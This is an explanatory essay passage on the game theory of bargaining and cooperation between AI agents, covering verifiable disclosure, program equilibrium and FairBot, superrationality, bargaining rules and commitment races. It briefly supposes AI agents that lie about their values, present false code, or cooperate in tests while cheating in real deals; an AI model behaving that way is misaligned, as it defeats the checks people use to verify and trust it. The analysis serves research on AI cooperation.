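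Greater intelligence could therefore make this obstacle worse. An agent that cares only about its own payoff, and can tell when a lie will work, loses the advantage that humans get from being honest. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a 2017 example in which an agent trained to negotiate by trial and error reached agreement with people less often than one trained to imitate humans. Developers could build agents that are honest even when lying would benefit them. Otherwise, the agents need a way to prove what they say.

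### Proving a claim

If people can prove what they know, self-interest alone may lead them to reveal it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed this in 1981. Suppose used cars come in ten grades, all equally common, and buyers will pay $1,000 per grade. Every seller has a certificate of the car's grade that is free to show and impossible to forge. If no one shows it, every car sells for the average of $5,500, so the owner of a grade 10 car shows the certificate and gets $10,000. Buyers then know that an uncertified car is at best a grade 9, and its price falls to $5,000. This gives the owner of a grade 9 car even more reason to show the certificate. The process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the owners of grade 1 cars stay silent and buyers know that any uncertified car is a grade 1.

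Unravelling can fail if showing the certificate is expensive, if buyers can't tell whether a seller has one, or if the other side would use the information to take the whole gain. Suppose a seller has no use for an object, a buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the seller names one final price. The seller's best price is $50. A buyer who values the object at $60 then gains $10, but would gain nothing after proving that value, because the seller would charge $60. A buyer who values it at $40 gains nothing either way. No buyer has a reason to disclose, so half of the possible deals fail and a quarter of the available gain is lost. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses such situations and finds that giving one party evidence it can disclose may even leave that party worse off.

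Less detailed evidence can work better here. If buyers could prove only that their value was below $50, the seller would charge those buyers $25 and keep the price at $50 for everyone else. Buyers with values between $25 and $50 would get the object and keep part of the gain, and the shortfall would drop from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent.

### When the proof exposes a weakness

Sometimes a party can't prove one fact without exposing another. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example of two countries on the verge of war. The version below adds some numbers.

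States A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B would win a war 40 per cent of the time if its army is weak and 70 per cent if it is strong, so war is worth 30 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak, and it can make only one offer. If A offers 60, B will accept in either case and A will keep 40. If A offers 30, a weak B will accept and A will keep 70, but a strong B will fight a war worth 20 to A, which gives A an average of 60. So A offers 30, and a strong B goes to war.

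If a strong B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, A would offer 60 or slightly more and they would avoid the war. But suppose A's inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences, and B would lose 15 in a surprise attack on it. Letting the inspectors in would leave a strong B with 45 instead of the 60 it expects from fighting, so it refuses inspection and fights. AI agents could face the same problem if they could prove a claim only by sharing their source code or all the parameters of a neural network, which might also show others how to exploit them.

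### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each party make its disclosure depend on what the other has committed to. It works in four steps:

1. Each party learns its own private facts.
2. Each submits a commitment device, such as a program, that determines both what the party will do and what it will reveal, depending on the other party's device.
3. If both devices are of the agreed kind, each party learns the other's facts, and they carry out the outcome that the devices specify for those facts.
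4. If one party has submitted some other device, the other party reveals nothing to it and carries out a punishment, such as refusing to trade.

B's device could open the country to inspectors only if A's device binds A to leave the weak point alone and to give B 65 if B's army is strong or 30 if it is weak. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A gets 35 instead of 20. If B is weak, both get what they would have got anyway. B can't pretend to be strong, because A sees how strong B's army is before the devices settle the split.

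DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, with such devices, any feasible outcome is an equilibrium if every party gets at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. This includes efficient outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out. Participation is still voluntary and nobody needs a subsidy, but the parties no longer have to rely on each other's unverified claims.

In the standard example, the traders could reveal their values and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value was higher. This would raise their average combined gain from $14.06 to the full $16.67. But a seller with a cost of zero would expect $25 from this arrangement and $28.13 from the sealed-offer game, where it can hide how eager it is to sell. All sellers with costs below about $15 would prefer the sealed-offer game, and would reveal their costs only because the buyer's device otherwise refused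 to trade.

If each program waits to see whether the other will disclose, they could wait forever. The version in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) prevents this by giving each program a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, with a shared random signal that makes both do so together. This leaves them slightly open to exploitation. If the chance is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

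Another difficulty is that a program's code may contain the facts its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code but do nothing outside the box except report what the devices had decided. If a copy tried to pass on anything the other agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

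The authors describe this as an idealised standard that no current human institution or AI system meets. Agents from different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitment devices, particularly if a commitment is encoded in a neural network's parameters. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that the devices may be incompatible.

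### If agents get better at lying as well

If Soto's argument about cheating also applies to lying, better lie detection might not help, because lying could improve just as fast. The seriousness of the problem depends partly on what the agents need to prove. It is hard to forge the outcome of a weapons test in front of a rival's inspectors. But an agent's lowest acceptable price is a fact about the agent itself, and the agent might alter a copy of itself to show a false price before handing the copy over. The secure box controls what leaves it, but doesn't prove that the copy inside matches the agent outside.

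Agents might not always need proof, because they could infer much about each other from public information. Suppose each trader in the standard example could narrow the other's value down to a $10 range. If the ranges didn't overlap, a price between them would suit both whenever a sale was worthwhile. If the ranges were identical, the average loss from missed deals would be at least about 26 cents, compared with $2.60 when the range is $100. However, an agent that benefits from secrecy has a reason to make itself harder to predict.

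As with cheating in general, detection only has to be likely enough to make lying unprofitable. Suppose the traders agree to report their values and trade at the price halfway between them. An inspector catches every lie with the same probability and never accuses an honest trader, and a trader caught lying loses the deal. A buyer with a value of $60 averages $9 by telling the truth and at most $12 by lying if never caught, so lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. The same threshold applies to every buyer and seller, so above it all worthwhile trades happen.

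But cancelling the deal also hurts the trader who was lied to. If the inspector catches a buyer whose value is $60 claiming it is $40, a seller whose cost is $20 would still gain by selling. The threat to cancel works only if the buyer believes the seller will walk away from a profitable sale.

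## Keeping agreements: enforcement, readable code and similar reasoning

Two parties can know everything relevant about each other and still fail to make a deal, because neither trusts the other to keep it. Within a country, people largely solve this problem with contracts and courts. States have no court that can force them to keep their agreements, and this can lead to war.

### Why states fight when a settlement would cost less

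A short calculation by Fearon shows how general the puzzle of war is. Suppose state A would beat state B with probability p, and by fighting they would lose the equivalent of fractions c_A and c_B of the disputed territory's value. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − c_A, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + c_B. These limits are c_A + c_B apart, so if fighting causes any loss, there is a split that both prefer to war. This is also true of unequal states. If A would win 80 per cent of the time and each side would lose 10 per cent of the territory's value, both prefer any split that gives A between 70 and 90 per cent.

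The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why two states would go to war when both would prefer a settlement. Fearon finds three reasons rational states might do so, all listed in the earlier table of causes: private information that a state may gain by misrepresenting, the inability to make credible commitments, and prizes that the states can't divide, such as a throne.

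Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually pay each other, trade concessions on different issues or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war at all. A war over such a prize is in effect a lottery, but fighting it harms both sides. They would do better with a peaceful lottery that gave them the same chances. If they fight anyway, it is because they can't commit to accepting the result.

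In Wei Dai's earlier example of the ten-sided die, B refuses to roll because A would attack even if it lost the roll, which would raise B's chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent. Attacking after a lost roll would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion to A, so someone would have to threaten A with a loss of more than that to make the roll binding. B also couldn't surrender at once in return for compensation for its lost 10 per cent chance, because A could take the payment back as soon as it controlled the country.

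Powell compares the free lottery to binding arbitration, which companies in a contract dispute often choose because it saves them both the cost of a trial. Arbitration works because the loser can't ignore the ruling.

A change in relative strength can cause a war even when the states can divide the territory as they like. Take the two evenly matched states from earlier, for which war is worth 40 each. Suppose that A will soon be able to win 80 per cent of the time. War will then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to A, so A will insist on at least 70 and B will get at most 30. B is better off attacking now, while war is still worth 40 to it. A would promise B a permanent share of 45 to prevent this, but A would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong.

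If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 65 per cent, A could insist on 55, leaving B with 45, and B would not attack. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force grows quickly, and by more than the parties together save by not fighting. In this example they save 20, while A's prospects improve by 30 in the first case and by 15 in the second.

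Better information would not prevent a war of this kind. Powell cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Superintelligent agents that had solved the problem of private information might therefore still fight, unless they could also bind themselves to agreements.

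### Programs that read each other's code

Software might be able to bind itself in a way states can't, because others could read its code before they act. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this with a game in which two players each submit a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

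In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prisoner cooperates by staying silent and defects by confessing. Suppose each prisoner submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each prisoner gets 3. If prisoner II submitted anything else, prisoner I's program would defect and prisoner II would get at most 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the prisoners play only once and nobody punishes them afterwards.

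This kind of cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs is enough to make them defect, even though a comment doesn't affect what a program does. Two programs with the same rule also defect if one is in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of approved partners, but this would help only with programs they had thought of in advance.

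A more flexible program could simulate the other program to see what it would do. But if both did this, each simulation would contain another simulation, and neither program would reach a decision. One solution is to give each program a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other, as DiGiovanni and Clifton do with their disclosure devices. Barasz and colleagues instead have the programs search for proofs.

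### How proof leads to cooperation

Their simplest program of this kind, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, FairBot never cooperates with a program that is going to defect, so no program can exploit it.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and at first all of them got it wrong.

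The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns statements for which we can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true". According to the theorem, any such statement is itself provable. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then has four steps:

1. The code of each FairBot shows that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the other will.
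2. A proof of P would contain a proof that each of them cooperates. Both searches would succeed, and both programs would cooperate. So if P is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 is itself something we can prove from the code. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem lets us prove a statement only if we can first show, within the proof system, that being provable would make it true. We can't show this for most statements, but we can for P, because a proof of P would cause the programs to cooperate.

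*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why the theorem holds in this case. Logicians can construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, both programs cooperate", and suppose that S had a proof. By checking that proof, we could also prove that S is provable. Together with S, this would give us a proof that both programs cooperate, and the programs would find it and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. That is what S states, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

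No real program can search for proofs forever. Critch proved that two FairBots that only check proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. They don't need to have the same code or even use the same programming language. If the limit is too low for them to prove anything, both defect.

Checking every possible proof would take far too long, because the number of proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that started with the known proof of cooperation would finish in a fraction of a second. They also show that cooperation doesn't require certainty. Suppose each program cooperates with 95 per cent probability if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. With a high enough limit on the length of proofs, both programs cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

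A program's default action matters a great deal. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule looks friendlier than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem yields a proof that both will defect. How such a program would fare against FairBot was an open question until Duclaux and colleagues showed that, in a specific proof system, the program cooperates and FairBot defects.

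Critch and colleagues think human institutions could learn from this. Before two organisations show each other their internal rules, each might adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. After inspecting each other, they could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each organisation's own policy would make the prediction come true, even though the statement wouldn't be a contract.

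### Reaching the frontier is possible but not guaranteed

The earlier general result about commitment devices, which game theorists call a folk theorem, also holds for readable programs. Roughly, any feasible outcome is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone, because the other players' programs can punish anyone who submits a different program.

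In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of 2 by confessing, so the theorem covers mutual silence, which pays each player 3. It also covers outcomes that are much less equal. For example, the programs could share a lottery in which both prisoners stay silent 70 per cent of the time and only prisoner I confesses the other 30 per cent. If the payoffs are treated as amounts, prisoner I gets 3.3 on average and prisoner II gets 2.1. Prisoner II would still do no better by submitting a different program, because the punishment would leave prisoner II with at most 2.

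Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If prisoner I has submitted a program that always defects, prisoner II's best reply is to defect as well, even after reading it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in any game, a pair of fixed moves that is an equilibrium when players cannot read each other's programs remains one at any degree of transparency. Readable code therefore lets players reach the frontier, but they may still end up below it.

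In Chicken, the agents also have to choose between several points on the frontier. If the drivers are programs that can read each other's code, both swerving becomes an equilibrium worth 6 each, because each program can drive on unless the other will swerve. But the two outcomes in which one driver gets 7 and the other gets 2 are still equilibria, and each driver prefers a different one. According to Barasz and colleagues, programs like FairBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining problem, without providing a way to solve it.

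When one equilibrium is better for everyone, competition might select it. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a version of FairBot. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other lost 1. In their simulations, programs that scored above the average became more common. All 1,000 populations began with random mixtures of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation.

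FairBots made this possible even when they were a minority. Suppose two-thirds of a population always cooperates and the rest are FairBots. A program that always defects gets 3 from the cooperators and 0 from the FairBots, for an average of 2, which is no more than everyone else gets. With fewer FairBots and nobody else to punish defectors, it would average more than everyone else.

The result depends partly on which programs take part. Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one particular program, and FairBot was one of the targets. The share of populations that reached full cooperation then fell to 97.5 per cent. Hostile programs of this kind could be more common or more varied among agents that design their own successors.

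### How much do the programs need to see?

Real agents will rarely be able to read each other completely, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability for each of the eight programs they might be facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that these probabilities remove. A transparency of 0 means the probabilities reveal nothing about the other program, and 1 means they identify it with certainty.

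They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were certain. The researchers tried two kinds of information, one in which programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike and another in which they were hard to tell apart if their code was similar.

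Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behaviour-based information and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, cooperation began at 0.14 with behaviour-based information and at 0.07 with code-based information. Programs that insisted on certainty cooperated only when transparency was complete.

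In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling. The single sharp threshold also depends on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not all at once.

With only eight known programs, these thresholds are a poor guide to how much real agents would need to see. A more general theorem in the same paper supposes that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the player chooses. The outcomes that fixed choices of program can sustain in equilibrium are then the same as if neither player could see any of the other's program. An agent could publish almost all of its code and still be untrustworthy if the hidden part determined whether it cheated. It could also keep most of its code secret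 and still be trustworthy, as long as the visible part ensured that it wouldn't cheat.

### Cooperating because the other reasons alike

Some writers think that two agents could cooperate without reading each other's code because they think alike. The argument goes back at least to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two perfectly rational prisoners in identical positions will make the same choice, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. Each prisoner should therefore expect either mutual silence or mutual confession, and mutual silence is better for both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

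The usual objection is that one prisoner's choice has no effect on the other's, so prisoner I does better by confessing whatever prisoner II does. Causal decision theory assesses the choice this way because it counts only the consequences an action causes.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory supports the other answer. It treats a decision as the result of a calculation that may take place in more than one mind. If both prisoners run the same calculation, they will either both stay silent or both confess, so each should choose as if deciding for both. Dai's updateless decision theory, and the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky later developed with Soares, build on similar ideas. People often call all three logical decision theories.

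Barasz and colleagues compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with readable code to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever is in the closed box, but people who take both usually find the closed box empty. A program whose code others can read is in a similar position, because the other program has already worked out what it will do. If it is built to reason that defecting can no longer do any harm, the other program will have predicted this and will defect too.

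Superrationality works only if the two agents are very similar. Suppose that whichever choice one prisoner makes, the other makes the same choice with probability r, and treat the payoffs as quantities rather than just rankings. A prisoner who stays silent has an expected payoff of 3r, and one who confesses has an expected payoff of 2r + 4(1 − r). Silence is better only if r is above 0.8. Two copies of the same AI system with the same information could easily exceed this threshold, but two strangers probably wouldn't, and two AIs from different developers might not either.

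The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also be able to deal with opponents who think differently. Barasz and colleagues quote his comparison with a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that the play was correct and the opponents were at fault. A logical decision theorist can reply that the theory recommends cooperation only when the other player is similar enough. But then each player needs a way to check this, and a cheat has a reason to fake similarity. Duclaux and colleagues mention earlier work on games with a form of partial transparency, in which each program sees only a number measuring how similar the two programs are.

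### When the parties are in different positions

Similar reasoning works best when both parties should do the same thing. In the version of Chicken used here, two superrational drivers would both swerve and get 6 each, which is on the frontier. But when two identical self-driving cars meet in the middle of a single-lane bridge, one has to reverse. If they reason identically from identical information, both will reverse or both will wait. They need something that distinguishes them, such as a coin toss or a rule that the car heading north goes first.

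The problem is harder if their interests differ. Suppose one of the vehicles is a lorry that would lose six minutes by reversing, while the other is a car that would lose two. They could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Lorry's average loss | Car's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The car always reverses | 0 minutes | 2 minutes |
| They toss a coin | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| The car reverses three times in four | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

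None of these rules is a Pareto improvement on another. The first wastes the least time in total, the second gives both vehicles the same chance of having to reverse, and the third makes their average losses equal. The drivers can't work out which rule to follow just from knowing that they are equally rational. If the lorry driver follows the first rule while the car driver insists on a coin toss, they may both wait on the bridge.

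Two drivers who didn't yet know which vehicle they would have might agree on the first rule, since each would lose only one minute on average. An agent using updateless decision theory reasons this way, following the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position. But an agent that has always driven the car may not accept that it could have been driving the lorry. Two agents that both accept the theory can still start with different beliefs about which positions they might have occupied. Barasz and colleagues leave open how their programs should handle games with several superrational solutions.

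### Neural networks and false code

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Their model assumes that the agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the calculations might take impossibly long.

Today's AI systems make both problems worse. A large neural network is billions of numbers that developers set through training, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "cooperate if the other side will". The argument about the two FairBots starts from a fact that anyone can prove from their code, but nobody knows how to prove a comparable fact about a large network. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into how networks work internally will help make such proofs possible.

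Testing is a weaker substitute, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal can cooperate in every test and cheat in the real deals. Anyone who relies only on the tests can't distinguish it from an honest agent, so the theorem about programs that look the same applies.

However, an agent might not need to be readable as a whole. Two AIs that don't understand each other could each put $1 million into an account controlled by a short program that both have checked. If one broke their agreement in a way the program could detect, the program would pay that AI's deposit to the other. This requires only that the program is readable and that neither AI can get at the money in any other way. Superintelligent agents could probably design such arrangements for many more kinds of deal than humans can.

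The arrangement is much less useful when the program doesn't control what is at stake, and useless if a party can show one program and run another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prisoner who shows false code gets 4 if nobody notices and 2 if the other side does, compared with 3 for honest cooperation. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of false programs to make this cheating unprofitable.

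In Dai's example of two states, B would need to do more than inspect A's code. It could rely on the die roll only if it also knew that the program it had inspected commanded A's army and that A had no other forces outside the program's control.

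## Dividing the gain: clashing demands and commitment races

Two parties that hide nothing from each other and keep every promise still have to decide who gets how much. When two states dispute a territory, every peaceful division of the whole territory is efficient, so they can agree to be efficient and still disagree about where to draw the border.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) separates this problem from ones like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners can agree on a better outcome and lack only a way to reach it, which readable code might provide. When two agents want different efficient outcomes, each agent is an obstacle to the other, and becoming more capable may not remove that obstacle.

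### Two reasonable rules that disagree

Two of the rules that economists call bargaining solutions are especially well known. John Nash published the Nash solution in 1950. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. Their rule starts from the largest gain each party could make if the other gained nothing, and picks the efficient outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of its own largest gain.

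Suppose two AI agents are dividing a stock of computing power, and neither can use any of it until they agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Agent 1 values a share x at √x, so each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. Agent 2 gets the rest and values it at its size, 1 − x. For agent 1 to get a payoff of u₁, its share must be u₁², so the frontier is u₂ = 1 − u₁².

The Nash solution maximises u₁(1 − u₁²). The derivative, 1 − 3u₁², is zero when u₁ = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and u₂ is then 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the payoff it would get from the whole stock. That payoff is 1 for both agents, so they get equal payoffs, and solving u = 1 − u² gives about 0.62 for each.

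| Rule | Agent 1's share of the stock | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Agent 1 prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the Nash rule, and agent 2 prefers the Nash rule. If each has bound itself to accept nothing less than its preferred rule would give it, agent 1 insists on 38 per cent of the stock and agent 2 on 67 per cent. These demands add up to 105 per cent, so neither agent gets anything. Agent 1 has lost a payoff of at least 0.58 by holding out for an extra 0.04, and agent 2 has lost at least 0.62 by holding out for an extra 0.05.

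The two rules differ on whether it matters how well a party could have done in outcomes that nobody is going to choose, and neither agent has made a mistake about fairness that more thought would obviously correct. Suppose agent 1 has no use for more than 49 per cent of the stock, which lowers its best possible payoff from 1 to 0.7. The Nash solution stays the same, because it is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.51, 0.74), because it takes into account agent 1's lower best possible payoff. This reverses the agents' preferences between the rules.

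### Choosing a rule is another bargain

Trying to agree on a rule first leads to the same kind of dispute, because each rule favours one of the agents. Torges points out that a rule for choosing rules would only move the dispute up another level. Meeting halfway doesn't solve the problem either. Halfway between the two solutions, agent 1 gets 36 per cent of the stock. If it had claimed that only equal shares were fair, meeting halfway between that and the Nash solution would have given it 42 per cent. An agent that expects to meet halfway therefore has a reason to adopt a more extreme idea of fairness.

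People who grow up in different places have different ideas of an acceptable deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Torges cites a 2005 study by Henrich and colleagues in which average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42 and 48 per cent. AI systems from different developers could differ similarly, since training tends to make a system compatible only with the kinds of partners it trained with.

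Knowing more can even make agreement harder. Torges quotes a 1989 argument by the political scientist Oran Young that negotiators who can see the whole frontier from the start go straight to tactics for securing their favourite point on it. Those who can't see it have to explore together. They may miss some of the possible gain, but they are less likely to deadlock.

For this reason, Torges thinks that today's developers may be better placed to settle such questions than the systems they build. Suppose two developers must choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules before they know whether agent 1 can use the whole stock or only 49 per cent of it. If both possibilities are equally likely, the choice of rule changes each agent's expected payoff by only about 0.01, compared with 0.04 or 0.05 when they know that agent 1 can use it all, so the developers would have much less to argue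 about. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the related point that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future.

### Commitment races

An agent that can't persuade another agent to accept its preferred outcome can try to leave that agent no better choice. In Chicken, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, who then gets 2 by swerving and 0 by driving on. The other driver therefore swerves, and the first driver gets 7. But if both drivers do this before either sees the other do it, they crash.

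*The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it is worried about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the rival's commitment, regardless of clock time. An agent that is good at prediction might work out, just by thinking, that its rival will never back down, and its best response is then to yield. A rival too simple to make such predictions can't be influenced in this way. Thinking for longer can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. Kokotajlo concludes that such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each has a reason to commit early.

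A numerical example of Chicken shows how strong this reason is. Suppose each driver can either commit without looking or wait to see what the other does. If one commits and the other waits, the one who commits gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both commit, they crash and get 0. If both wait, assume that they both swerve and get 6 each. Let q be the chance that the other driver commits. Committing is then worth 7(1 − q) on average and waiting is worth 2q + 6(1 − q), so committing is better whenever q is less than one-third. Two drivers who each put the chance at 20 per cent will therefore both commit and crash.

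A delay in communication can have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

In Kokotajlo's own example, two AGIs want to protect themselves. After thinking briefly about game theory, they modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. In the computing-power example, they would be fighting over 5 per cent of the stock.

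One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that humans are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its code to do so. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't make the threat credible. An AI might also have less reason to worry about retaliation or its reputation. And humans do fight costly wars, especially where there is no authority above them.

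*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents have no real need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, so it can put off looking and think for as long as it likes. It can also commit to a penalty that depends on how far the demands overlap. Under the proposed rule, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent of a pie, each ends up with 47 per cent. But the penalty grows quickly, and if both demand 60 per cent, each gets only 20.

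The plan's author later found a flaw in it. An agent following the plan seems to lose nothing by adding an exception that lets it give in to any rival that committed without knowing about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged such a rival, and giving in avoids a fight. But if many agents add this exception, committing blindly to a large demand becomes advantageous again.

### Yudkowsky's reply

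Yudkowsky proposes refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and you think $5 each is fair. The other player demands $6 and threatens to leave you both with nothing if you refuse. If you always accept, you encourage such demands, and if you always refuse, you lose $4 each time. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is less than they would have got by asking for an even split.

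The timing of the other player's commitment doesn't matter, so players gain nothing by racing to commit first. The rule also differs from the policy of Kokotajlo's two AGIs because players punish only as much as needed to remove the profit.

The table shows how the rule treats larger demands. The last column gives the results of one experiment with people, as reported in a wiki entry on the *ultimatum game*.

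| Demand | Accepted under the rule (just under) | Demander's average | Other player's average | Share of the $10 lost | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always) | $5 | $5 | 0% | 96% |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | 17% | 79% |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | 29% | 45% |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | 37.5% | 27% |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | 44% | 20% |

People in this experiment were already doing something similar. A player who demanded $6 from them would have averaged $4.74, compared with $4.80 for an equal split, and larger demands would have done much worse. But in this case, the more reflective players were easier to exploit. Among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, about 92 per cent accepted when the other player kept $6, so demanding $6 from them would have averaged $5.52, compared with $4.95 for an equal split.

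If everyone who makes unfair demands is seeking profit and knows Yudkowsky's rule, the demands should stop and nothing will be lost. But the rule loses money when the disagreement is sincere. Suppose you think $5 is fair and the other player believes $6 is. They will keep asking for $6, and the deal will fail about one time in six, so the two of you will get an average of about $8.33 of the $10. If you also thought you deserved $6, you would see $4 as the other player's fair share and accept with a probability just under 4/6, so about a third of the money would be lost on average.

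This is still far better than a complete breakdown. In the dispute over computing power, suppose agent 2 demands the Nash solution but agent 1 considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair. Agent 1 would accept with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or about 93 per cent, so they would lose about 7 per cent of the gain on average.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) contains an earlier version that doesn't involve chance. Two players play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In total, they get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, while the other player sincerely prefers (11, 13). Accepting (11, 13) would reward other players for changing their idea of fairness in their own favour. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because the other player then gets less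 than the 12 you consider fair. You both get more than 8, but you knowingly settle for a result below the frontier.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. In this example, both would do better, getting (11, 12) instead of (10, 11). But the player who gets 12 would get it whether they asked for 12 or 13, so they would lose nothing by exaggerating. Some waste is needed to discourage exaggeration, though very little is enough if every agent responds to even slight incentives.

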